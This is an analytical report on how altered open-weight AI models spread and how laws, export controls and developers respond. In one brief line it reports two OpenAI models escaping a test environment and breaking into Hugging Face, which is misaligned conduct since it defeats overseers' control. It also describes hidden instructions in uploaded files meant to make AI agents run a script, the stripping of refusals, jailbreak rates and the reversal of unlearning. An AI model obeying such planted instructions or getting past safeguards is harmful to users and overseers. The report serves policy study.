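### The jump after late 2025

People published about 89 original altered models a month during the first 22 months that 10a Labs studied, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The increase followed the release of a free program that automated the work, which had previously required some knowledge of how language models work internally. The number of models made with this program rose from none in October 2025 to 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. The number of makers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055.

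The program probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026, which left roughly 150 a month, still well above the old rate. Some of those may also have come from the program, because many makers do not state their method.

One volunteer's free software thus changed the supply of altered models within weeks. This was considerable influence for a single decentralized actor, though it depended on companies continuing to publish new models. American and European models were the starting point for 57 percent of the repositories and Chinese models for 38 percent. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, then settled near half. 10a Labs attributes the rise more to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models than to any preference for Chinese models.

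### Many makers, few repackagers

The survey's main finding is that redistributing altered models is much more concentrated than making them. Of the 1,055 known makers, 61 percent published only one model, while three accounts produced 52 percent of the 8,164 repackaged copies.

The largest of the three accounts, with 2,905 copies, is run by a self-described team that takes public requests for models to convert. The operator of the second chose models whose descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". The third belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, few of them altered. He also says he belongs to the team behind the largest account, so the three accounts may be only two separate operations.

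The contrast is a little less sharp than it sounds, because a small group also accounts for much of the production. Only 22 makers, about 2 percent of the total, produced 31 percent of the originals, and Sokhansanj had found that the top 5 percent of producers accounted for 60 percent of models. Many other makers produced only one.

People had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, but some far more than others. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people. If a host deletes an original, its copies remain under other accounts and sometimes on other sites, which is why the survey calls redistribution the "persistence layer".

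In November 2026, researchers at Malspark found five repositories on Hugging Face with harmful files, at least four of them advertised as uncensored models. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the others held hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. The files endangered the hobbyists who downloaded them. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. An identical copy of one file was still available that day in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models at home.

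10a Labs concludes that action against a few repackagers would affect more of the supply than similar action against makers. Banning three repackagers would remove half of the copies, while banning the 22 busiest makers would remove less than a third of the originals and none of the copies other people had made. Most people need the copies because the originals are often too large for a home computer.

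An account that publishes a large share of today's copies could still be replaced within weeks. The repackagers work from public files with largely automated methods, and they lead because they have the equipment and are used to doing the work. The second-largest account has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, and the firm reports that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere. The firm did not measure whether fewer new copies appeared afterward, which would be the best test of its conclusion.

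The student's account mostly serves people who want ordinary models in a convenient format, and a ban on repackagers would take it away from them too.

### What people build with altered models

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses altered models and identified 1,643 applications among 44,705 candidates. Chatbots made up 37 percent of the applications, while security tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 percent. 10a Labs judged 411 applications, or 25 percent, explicitly malicious and the other 75 percent ambiguous.

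The 25 percent classed as malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", some of which could be legal. The survey had no category for harmless software, so a project meant only as a blunter writing assistant counts as ambiguous. Most of the projects were obscure. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), an average of seven each. The survey counts published projects and does not trace any of them to a victim, so the evidence of harm is much thinner than for sexual deepfakes.

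New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before the jump in the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama. The survey found that the instructions for 43 percent of applications mentioned Ollama, while only 14 percent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. A later family of models by Hartford powered 30 percent of applications, largely because Ollama's library offered it by default. Developers seem to have used whatever was easiest to install, and to have been influenced more by which models an intermediary offered than by how many existed.

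Businesses use the same channels. Venice.ai, a small company that sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford, and volunteers then repackaged it 73 times. No state or large company directed this work, but Venice.ai paid for part of it, which makes it hard to separate hobbyists from industry.

### Hugging Face's policy and its sale

Hugging Face's rules could apply to many of these models. Its content policy prohibits material that is designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, or that generates malicious code, according to the May 2026 text archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy also lets the company restrict other content if it sees a new risk, ConductAtlas notes. Users can report a model, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

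A model without refusals is not necessarily designed for attacks. Hugging Face appears to have made this distinction in early October 2026, when it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The maker had advertised this version for offensive hacking. But in November, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another altered version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. A different maker's version remained available with the description "built for offensive cybersecurity" and a claim that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one version and left the others.

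A rule that depends on how makers describe their models is easy to evade, since they can upload the same file under a blander name. It may still hinder casual misuse. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it was unhelpful to have models without safeguards available to everyone on Hugging Face. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how models refuse, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available.

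Removing a developer's safeguards also matters less when they are already weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia reports that the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and promises to keep it open to models from every developer. Nvidia gains when more people run models, because many of them buy its chips, but it also has more to lose than a start-up if one of those models is involved in a serious crime. The announcement lists safety among the things Nvidia can help improve, but does not mention altered models.

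Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that US Justice Department officials were asking in October whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". They were asking about competition, not misuse. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the sale still needed regulators' approval. A government therefore has a say in who controls the main host, even though it has little direct control over a thousand scattered makers.

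### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

One way developers could make altered models less dangerous is to filter dangerous material out of the data before pretraining. An attacker who removes such a model's refusals gains less, because the model never learned that material.

Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about biological weapons by filtering the training data, according to a review by Casper and colleagues. Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the review, led a 2025 experiment in which filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. Training the filtered models on as many as 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats largely failed to restore the missing knowledge. However, the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search engine.

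Filtering was also ineffective when OpenAI researchers tried it on gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to work out why results differ. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes material on a whole field of science or engineering. It does not durably prevent simpler behavior, such as writing insults, and it has not worked well for narrow scientific topics.

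Filters also miss some harmful documents and discard some harmless ones (O'Brien's discarded many). A developer may not learn that a filter was too weak until the end of an expensive training run. Larger models might also need stricter filters, since they can sometimes piece together knowledge from scattered hints.

The other approach is to train a finished model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge or resist being retrained. This has worked less well. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that people can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. They consider filtering more robust, but describe protections for open-weight models overall as immature. The Waterloo and FAR.AI team's success against every model it tested in August 2026 is consistent with that judgment.

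Filtering training data would move some power from hobbyists back to the companies that train models, because a hobbyist with a laptop can remove a refusal much more easily than teach a model a science. But filtering suits biology better than hacking, and makers openly advertise some altered models for hacking. Code that attacks a system can be almost the same as code that tests its defenses, and programming skill is one of the main things customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues note that this puts safety in conflict with commercial aims. Some developers have done some filtering anyway. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from the training data of a model released in October 2026.

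Developers can also attack their own model before they publish it. Casper and colleagues recommend testing how dangerous a model becomes after deliberate tampering, and giving outsiders limited access before release. A developer that finds a serious problem then can still retrain the model or keep its weights private.

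## How long AI legislation took, and what it said about open weights

Until August 2025, no law in Europe or the United States required a developer to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. Kokotajlo and Duettmann and colleagues had both expected Western legislators to do little. The dates of five laws show how slow legislators were, but a faster law might not have affected open-weight models.

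### From four months to seven years

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 21, 2021 | June 13, 2024 | February 2, 2025 | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |
| China's interim measures on generative AI services | April 11, 2023 | July 2023 | August 15, 2023 | August 15, 2023 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 7, 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | – | – |
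| California's SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

China took four months to get from a draft to binding duties, California took 12 with SB 53, and the EU took 45. The SB 53 figure slightly understates California's time, because the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that set its start date to January 2027.

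China was fastest partly because no legislature had to vote, and a group of government agencies wrote a short set of rules for one kind of service. The EU needed a parliament and most of 27 national governments to agree on a law that also covers hiring software, police systems and medical devices. An American executive order would be a fairer comparison for the Chinese rules, since a president can issue one in a day and a successor can revoke it as quickly.

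The EU's final date moved because its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, rely on technical standards that were not ready. The law presumes that a company following the official standards complies, so companies wanted to see them first. The Commission, the EU's executive, requested the standards in May 2023. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. National governments were also late. They were due to give the Commission a contact point for supervision in August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

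On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The postponement took EU institutions eight months, compared with 38 months to adopt the Act itself. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing them.

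The duties for general-purpose models matter more for open weights, and the postponement did not change their start date of August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make models comply if they were already on the market when the duties began.

### Generations of models

OpenAI's numbered models give a rough measure of how far the technology moved in the meantime. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

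| Law and period | New numbered generations | Some open-weight releases in the period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to adoption | 1 | LLaMA, Llama 2 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement in August 2026 | 2 | The same, then Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1, gpt-oss |
| China's measures, draft to first duties | 0 | Llama 2 |
| SB 1047, introduction to veto | 0 | Llama 3.1 |
| SB 53, introduction to first duties | 1 | DeepSeek's R1, gpt-oss |
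| RAISE Act, introduction to signature | 1 | gpt-oss |

These numbers are based on product names, so they leave out some large steps. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, less than three weeks before the veto of SB 1047. Counting o1 as a generation would add one to the totals for both that bill and the EU's longer period.

The capability lag is more useful for judging diffusion. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Even with a 22-month lag, anything a closed model could do when the Commission proposed the law would have been available in an open-weight model 16 months before the law was adopted.

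But a faster EU law would not have helped much. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. If they had finished within a year, before ChatGPT, the AI Act would probably have had few rules that applied to the models hobbyists later altered.

### The EU's partial exemption

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes guidelines under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

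Open-weight models can be exempt from the first two duties under the European Commission's official text of *Article 53*. The license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Foreign developers who qualify also don't need a representative in the EU. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

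The exemption has two limits. First, developers lose it if they make money from the model. Under the guidelines, this includes charging only commercial users, or collecting personal data from people who download the model unless this is strictly for security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Second, the exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, an open license is not a sufficient reason to exempt such a model.

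Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Protection from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download the weights. The Commission can order a company to take a model off the market, but the order does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The threshold also misses some capable models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek reported that R1's base model used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That puts R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025 under a permissive license, at about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but people may have copied the weights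 by the time it does.

The law is even more lenient toward people who modify models. They count as providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then they need to document only the changes. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, someone fine-tuning the whole model would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A hobbyist who removes its refusals with 10 million tokens uses 1/500,000 of that amount.

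The Commission set this threshold so that small businesses could adapt models without heavy paperwork. As a result, almost none of the makers in the 10a Labs survey would have duties as providers of general-purpose models. Hosting sites usually have none either, because the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes is an exception, since it can apply to anyone who supplies such a system. Otherwise, the EU regulates the company that developed the original model and places few duties on people who remove its safeguards or distribute it.

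### SB 1047 and responsibility for other people's changes

SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for some of those later steps. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

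This duty extended to versions that other people had fine-tuned. Someone else would have become the responsible developer only by spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning. For a model just over the 10^26 threshold, that is 30 percent of the original computing, close to the EU's one-third. But when fine-tuning fell short of these limits, SB 1047 explicitly gave the original developer a duty of care for the altered model.

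Critics thought this would end the open release of leading American models. Meta opposed the bill, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared AI to an electric motor, which people can put in a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate uses rather than the technology itself.

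Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that very few developers would ever spend $100 million on training. Wiener also amended the shutdown requirement so that developers no longer had to be able to shut down copies of their models outside their control.

The two sides disagreed about what reasonable care could mean for weights that anyone can alter. If a model is too weak to help cause mass casualties, a developer can publish it even though people may remove its refusals. If it is strong enough to help, the developer has no reliable way to keep it safe after publication, except perhaps by filtering its training data, and the careful choice may be to keep it closed. SB 1047 would therefore have burdened the release of weak models little and come close to banning the release of dangerous ones. Critics were right that the bill could stop some releases,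 but its supporters most wanted to stop those same releases.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. The release of DeepSeek's R1 less than four months later gave this argument some support, since its base model had used about a thirtieth of the computing needed to fall under SB 1047.

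Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the duty of care. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. SB 53 treats open and closed models alike, and developers have no general duty to prevent harm from versions of their models that other people make. New York's changes to the RAISE Act brought it close to SB 53. Both laws require large companies to explain their precautions, but neither stops them from publishing a dangerous model. Start-ups below the revenue threshold are exempt from most of the duties.

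### China's rules for public services

China's 2023 measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected behavior.

Research institutes and companies that do not serve the Chinese public are exempt. A company can therefore train a model and publish its weights for foreign users without complying, but a firm that builds a public chatbot in China on the same weights must comply. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

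This puts the duties on a business that the authorities can find, but does little about copies running on private computers or in other countries. The quickest of the five laws was not designed to control diffusion, and DeepSeek published R1 while that law was in force. Legislative speed alone is therefore a poor measure of a government's influence on open-weight models.

### Washington's changing advice

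As Duettmann and colleagues had expected, Congress passed no general AI law in these years, so federal policy depended on presidents. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. It also asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights.

Commerce published its advice in July 2024. The advice focused on marginal risk, the danger that publishing weights adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. Commerce found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This approach would have let the government respond to new evidence only if officials kept collecting it.

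President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. The order had lasted less than 15 months. In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, partly so that the models would become the standard in other countries. It left developers to decide whether to release their models' weights.

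By late 2026 officials had become worried about the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use these models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The company said that most of its AI comes from American models and that it runs the Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

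The officials hoped publicity would discourage companies without a formal restriction, which could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a rule. Two Republican committee chairs in the House had also begun investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. In September senators had proposed a separate disclosure measure for certain AI companies, as Gold reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the measure.

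A disclosure rule would suit a government that wants to influence large businesses. Officials would learn which firms depend on Chinese suppliers, but not whether a criminal is using an altered copy of Qwen. A ban would go further. That November, however, Meyers (2026) questioned in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement one.

In three years, the federal government moved from studying open weights to encouraging them, and then to discouraging Chinese ones. None of these policies required a developer to keep weights private. The sudden order of June 2026 did restrict access to some advanced models, but it concerned a company whose models were closed.

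### Whether companies complied early

Developers may change a product because they expect a law, before it comes into force. If this happened often, the dates in the table would understate the power of states.

Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but restricted access to invited users. It opened the service to everyone on August 31, after the authorities had approved it and about two weeks after China's new rules took effect. The government's approval clearly affected the date, though Baidu may also have wanted time to improve the product.

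The EU is a better test because its duties for general-purpose models were binding for a year before the Commission could impose fines. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the supervisors as very cooperative that year, which gave providers time to prepare documents and sign a voluntary code of practice. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, so he saw their dealings with the supervisors directly but has an interest in how they look.

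Özcan and colleagues report that the French developer Mistral had committed to the code, which encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release. Meta refused to sign. A separate code on labeling AI-generated content had more than 180 signatories before the labeling rules took effect, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). OpenAI signed that code and extended its digital labels to audio. Signing either code is a promise to follow it and doesn't show whether a company has complied.

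The training-data summaries are better evidence, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. Many companies had published little or nothing by August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That month the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had not published the summary or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. Some may have had an excuse, since developers of older models have until 2027 to comply. Still, if companies neglected a public form for a year because nobody could fine them, it is hard to assume that they were taking more expensive safety measures in private.

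Several of the leading laboratories' safety frameworks came before the laws, though they resemble early compliance. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, when the EU had only just reached a political agreement on the AI Act and nobody had introduced SB 1047. In these cases, legislators largely copied what companies were already doing. SB 53 did lead to some new paperwork, including a compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. A legal duty also makes it harder for a company to abandon its framework later.

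The year without fines also included serious failures. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code in 2025, months before Grok posted its sexualized images. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, days before the Commission's powers began. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use those powers had few staff. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post, though Euractiv reported that OpenAI had also notified the EU under the AI Act.

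The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24, only three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) linked the requests to that summer's incidents. They covered protection against theft, access for outside testers and monitoring of models after release. The detailed procedure for testing models and imposing fines had taken effect only on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

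All of this evidence is about companies with offices, lawyers and revenue to lose. Hobbyists had little reason to prepare, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models hardly applied to them. Those duties took effect in August 2025, a few months before the jump in altered models.

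## Chip export controls and the rise of Chinese open-weight models

The US government restricted exports of AI chips before any of those five laws took effect. An export control requires a government license to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose these controls without a vote in Congress, and since October 2022 it has used them to keep the best AI chips out of China. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and nearly all of them depend on American designs or equipment. The controls were therefore probably the strongest power any state had over AI development abroad, yet Chinese companies still became the leading publishers of open-weight models.

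### Four years of chip rules

The 2022 rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later the bureau restricted those chips too by basing the definition mainly on processing performance, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. Each later rule closed a route that the previous one had left open.

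| Date | What the US government closed off | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sales to China of the best AI chips and of equipment for making similar ones | The A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | The A800 and H800, and sales to Chinese companies' branches abroad | The H20, and chips rented in foreign data centers |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need | Existing stocks |
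| January 2025 | Unlicensed chip sales to most of the world, and exports of some closed models' weights (never enforced) | Published weights |
| April 2025 | The H20, until the government reversed its decision that summer | Rented chips |
| November 2026 | Large amounts of rented computing power, and most unlicensed chip sales to five more countries | Small amounts of rented computing power |

US chip export policy has loosened as well as tightened. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

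The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the only rule in the table that covered models as well as hardware. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, it excluded any model whose weights were public. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the Biden administration announced the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights.

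Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Data centers that already had such customers on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, though American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. It also leaves Chinese chip designers fewer ways to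 have advanced chips made in other countries.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model in just under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score. The same run would have taken about five months on 760 chips. Under the rule, a developer without a license could therefore rent enough chips for small projects, but training a large model on them would be very slow.

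### From R1 to the models of 2026

Nvidia could legally sell DeepSeek's H800 chips to China until October 2023, so a gap in the first export rule helped produce R1. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the base model at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but it suggested that a company with restricted hardware could come close to the frontier.

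Other Chinese companies published large models in quick succession. Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April 2025. In July, Moonshot published Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) published GLM-4.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 followed in January 2026, then Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 in February. Z.ai released its models while on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that American suppliers generally need a license to sell to.

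### Why the companies publish their weights

In a joint report of November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party call open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy by Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the committees, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power help China's leading developers survive heavy losses while charging prices that American companies struggle to match.

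The report presents one party's case. Two Republican chairmen wrote it, partly from classified briefings, and the committees consulted American frontier developers, who compete with the Chinese companies. The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight program and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

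The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent billions of dollars to replace. They rightly add that a model is harder to trace, since people can rename it and build it into other products. But the comparison exaggerates the developer's power, because a developer cannot switch off a model that customers have already downloaded. Customers might lose access to future versions, which matters in a field that moves this fast, but they would have time to find a replacement.

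State support also does not show that the state made the companies publish their weights. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and in October 2026 it reportedly raised $15 billion from two Chinese companies, Tencent and the battery maker CATL (ChinaTechNews.com, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot was considering a $5 billion share sale in Hong Kong with the help of Western banks, and notes that the US controls restricted chips but not capital. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how they release weights, according to the research firm Trivium China. The companies seem to have been more willing to publish their weights than the ministry was to let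 them.

Commercial reasons can explain much of this behavior. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract talented engineers. Open weights also suit foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server. Airbnb, for instance, can run Qwen through American providers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance drive American adoption, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price. They also note that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which they see as the point when dependence starts to cost money. But giving away a product to win customers and charging the biggest ones later is an ordinary business strategy.

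The third explanation is the chip shortage. A company that sells access to a closed model has to supply the computing power for every answer, but if it publishes the weights, its users supply much of that power. The US controls may therefore have made open release more attractive and encouraged the spread of models, which they were meant to slow. But a shortage is not necessary for open release. Meta had plenty of chips when it published Llama, and Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses.

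Commercial strategy is the best supported of the three explanations because it also accounts for why American and French companies published weights, though they received no Chinese subsidies and faced no US chip controls. State support probably affects how long Chinese companies can afford the strategy, and the chip shortage makes publishing weights cheaper than keeping them private.

### Distillation

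Developers who are short of computing power can also save some of it through distillation. They send many questions to a stronger "teacher" model, collect its answers, and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The student learns from worked solutions instead of having to discover them by trial and error, and the developers don't need the teacher's weights. Hobbyists did this on a small scale in 2023 when they fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT.

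DeepSeek measured the advantage of training a model on examples from a stronger one. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error, and the model solved 47 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same starting model on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it solved 73 percent.

Anyone may copy DeepSeek's R1, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The committees conclude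 that much of China's apparent progress rests on extraction from American models, but if Anthropic's figures are roughly right, companies relied on it to very different degrees.

Developers that use distillation still need chips for expensive pretraining, and they need access to each new teacher model to keep up. American companies can interrupt that access by detecting and closing suspicious accounts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that these defenses have slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. In this case, private companies limited diffusion by controlling their own services.

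### How much the controls slowed

The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images to look for the effect of the chip controls. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. One of its four buildings was not yet running. They counted the cooling units on the buildings and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which gave a capacity of 286 megawatts for computing equipment. They used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside.

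The chips in operation at the Chinese site were equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, or between 3 and 12 percent if we take the figure for Colossus 2 as exact.

A comparison of two sites cannot measure the gap between two countries, because China could build more sites. But chip production also suggests that China is behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They attribute this partly to export controls, which limit Huawei's most important ways to expand, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

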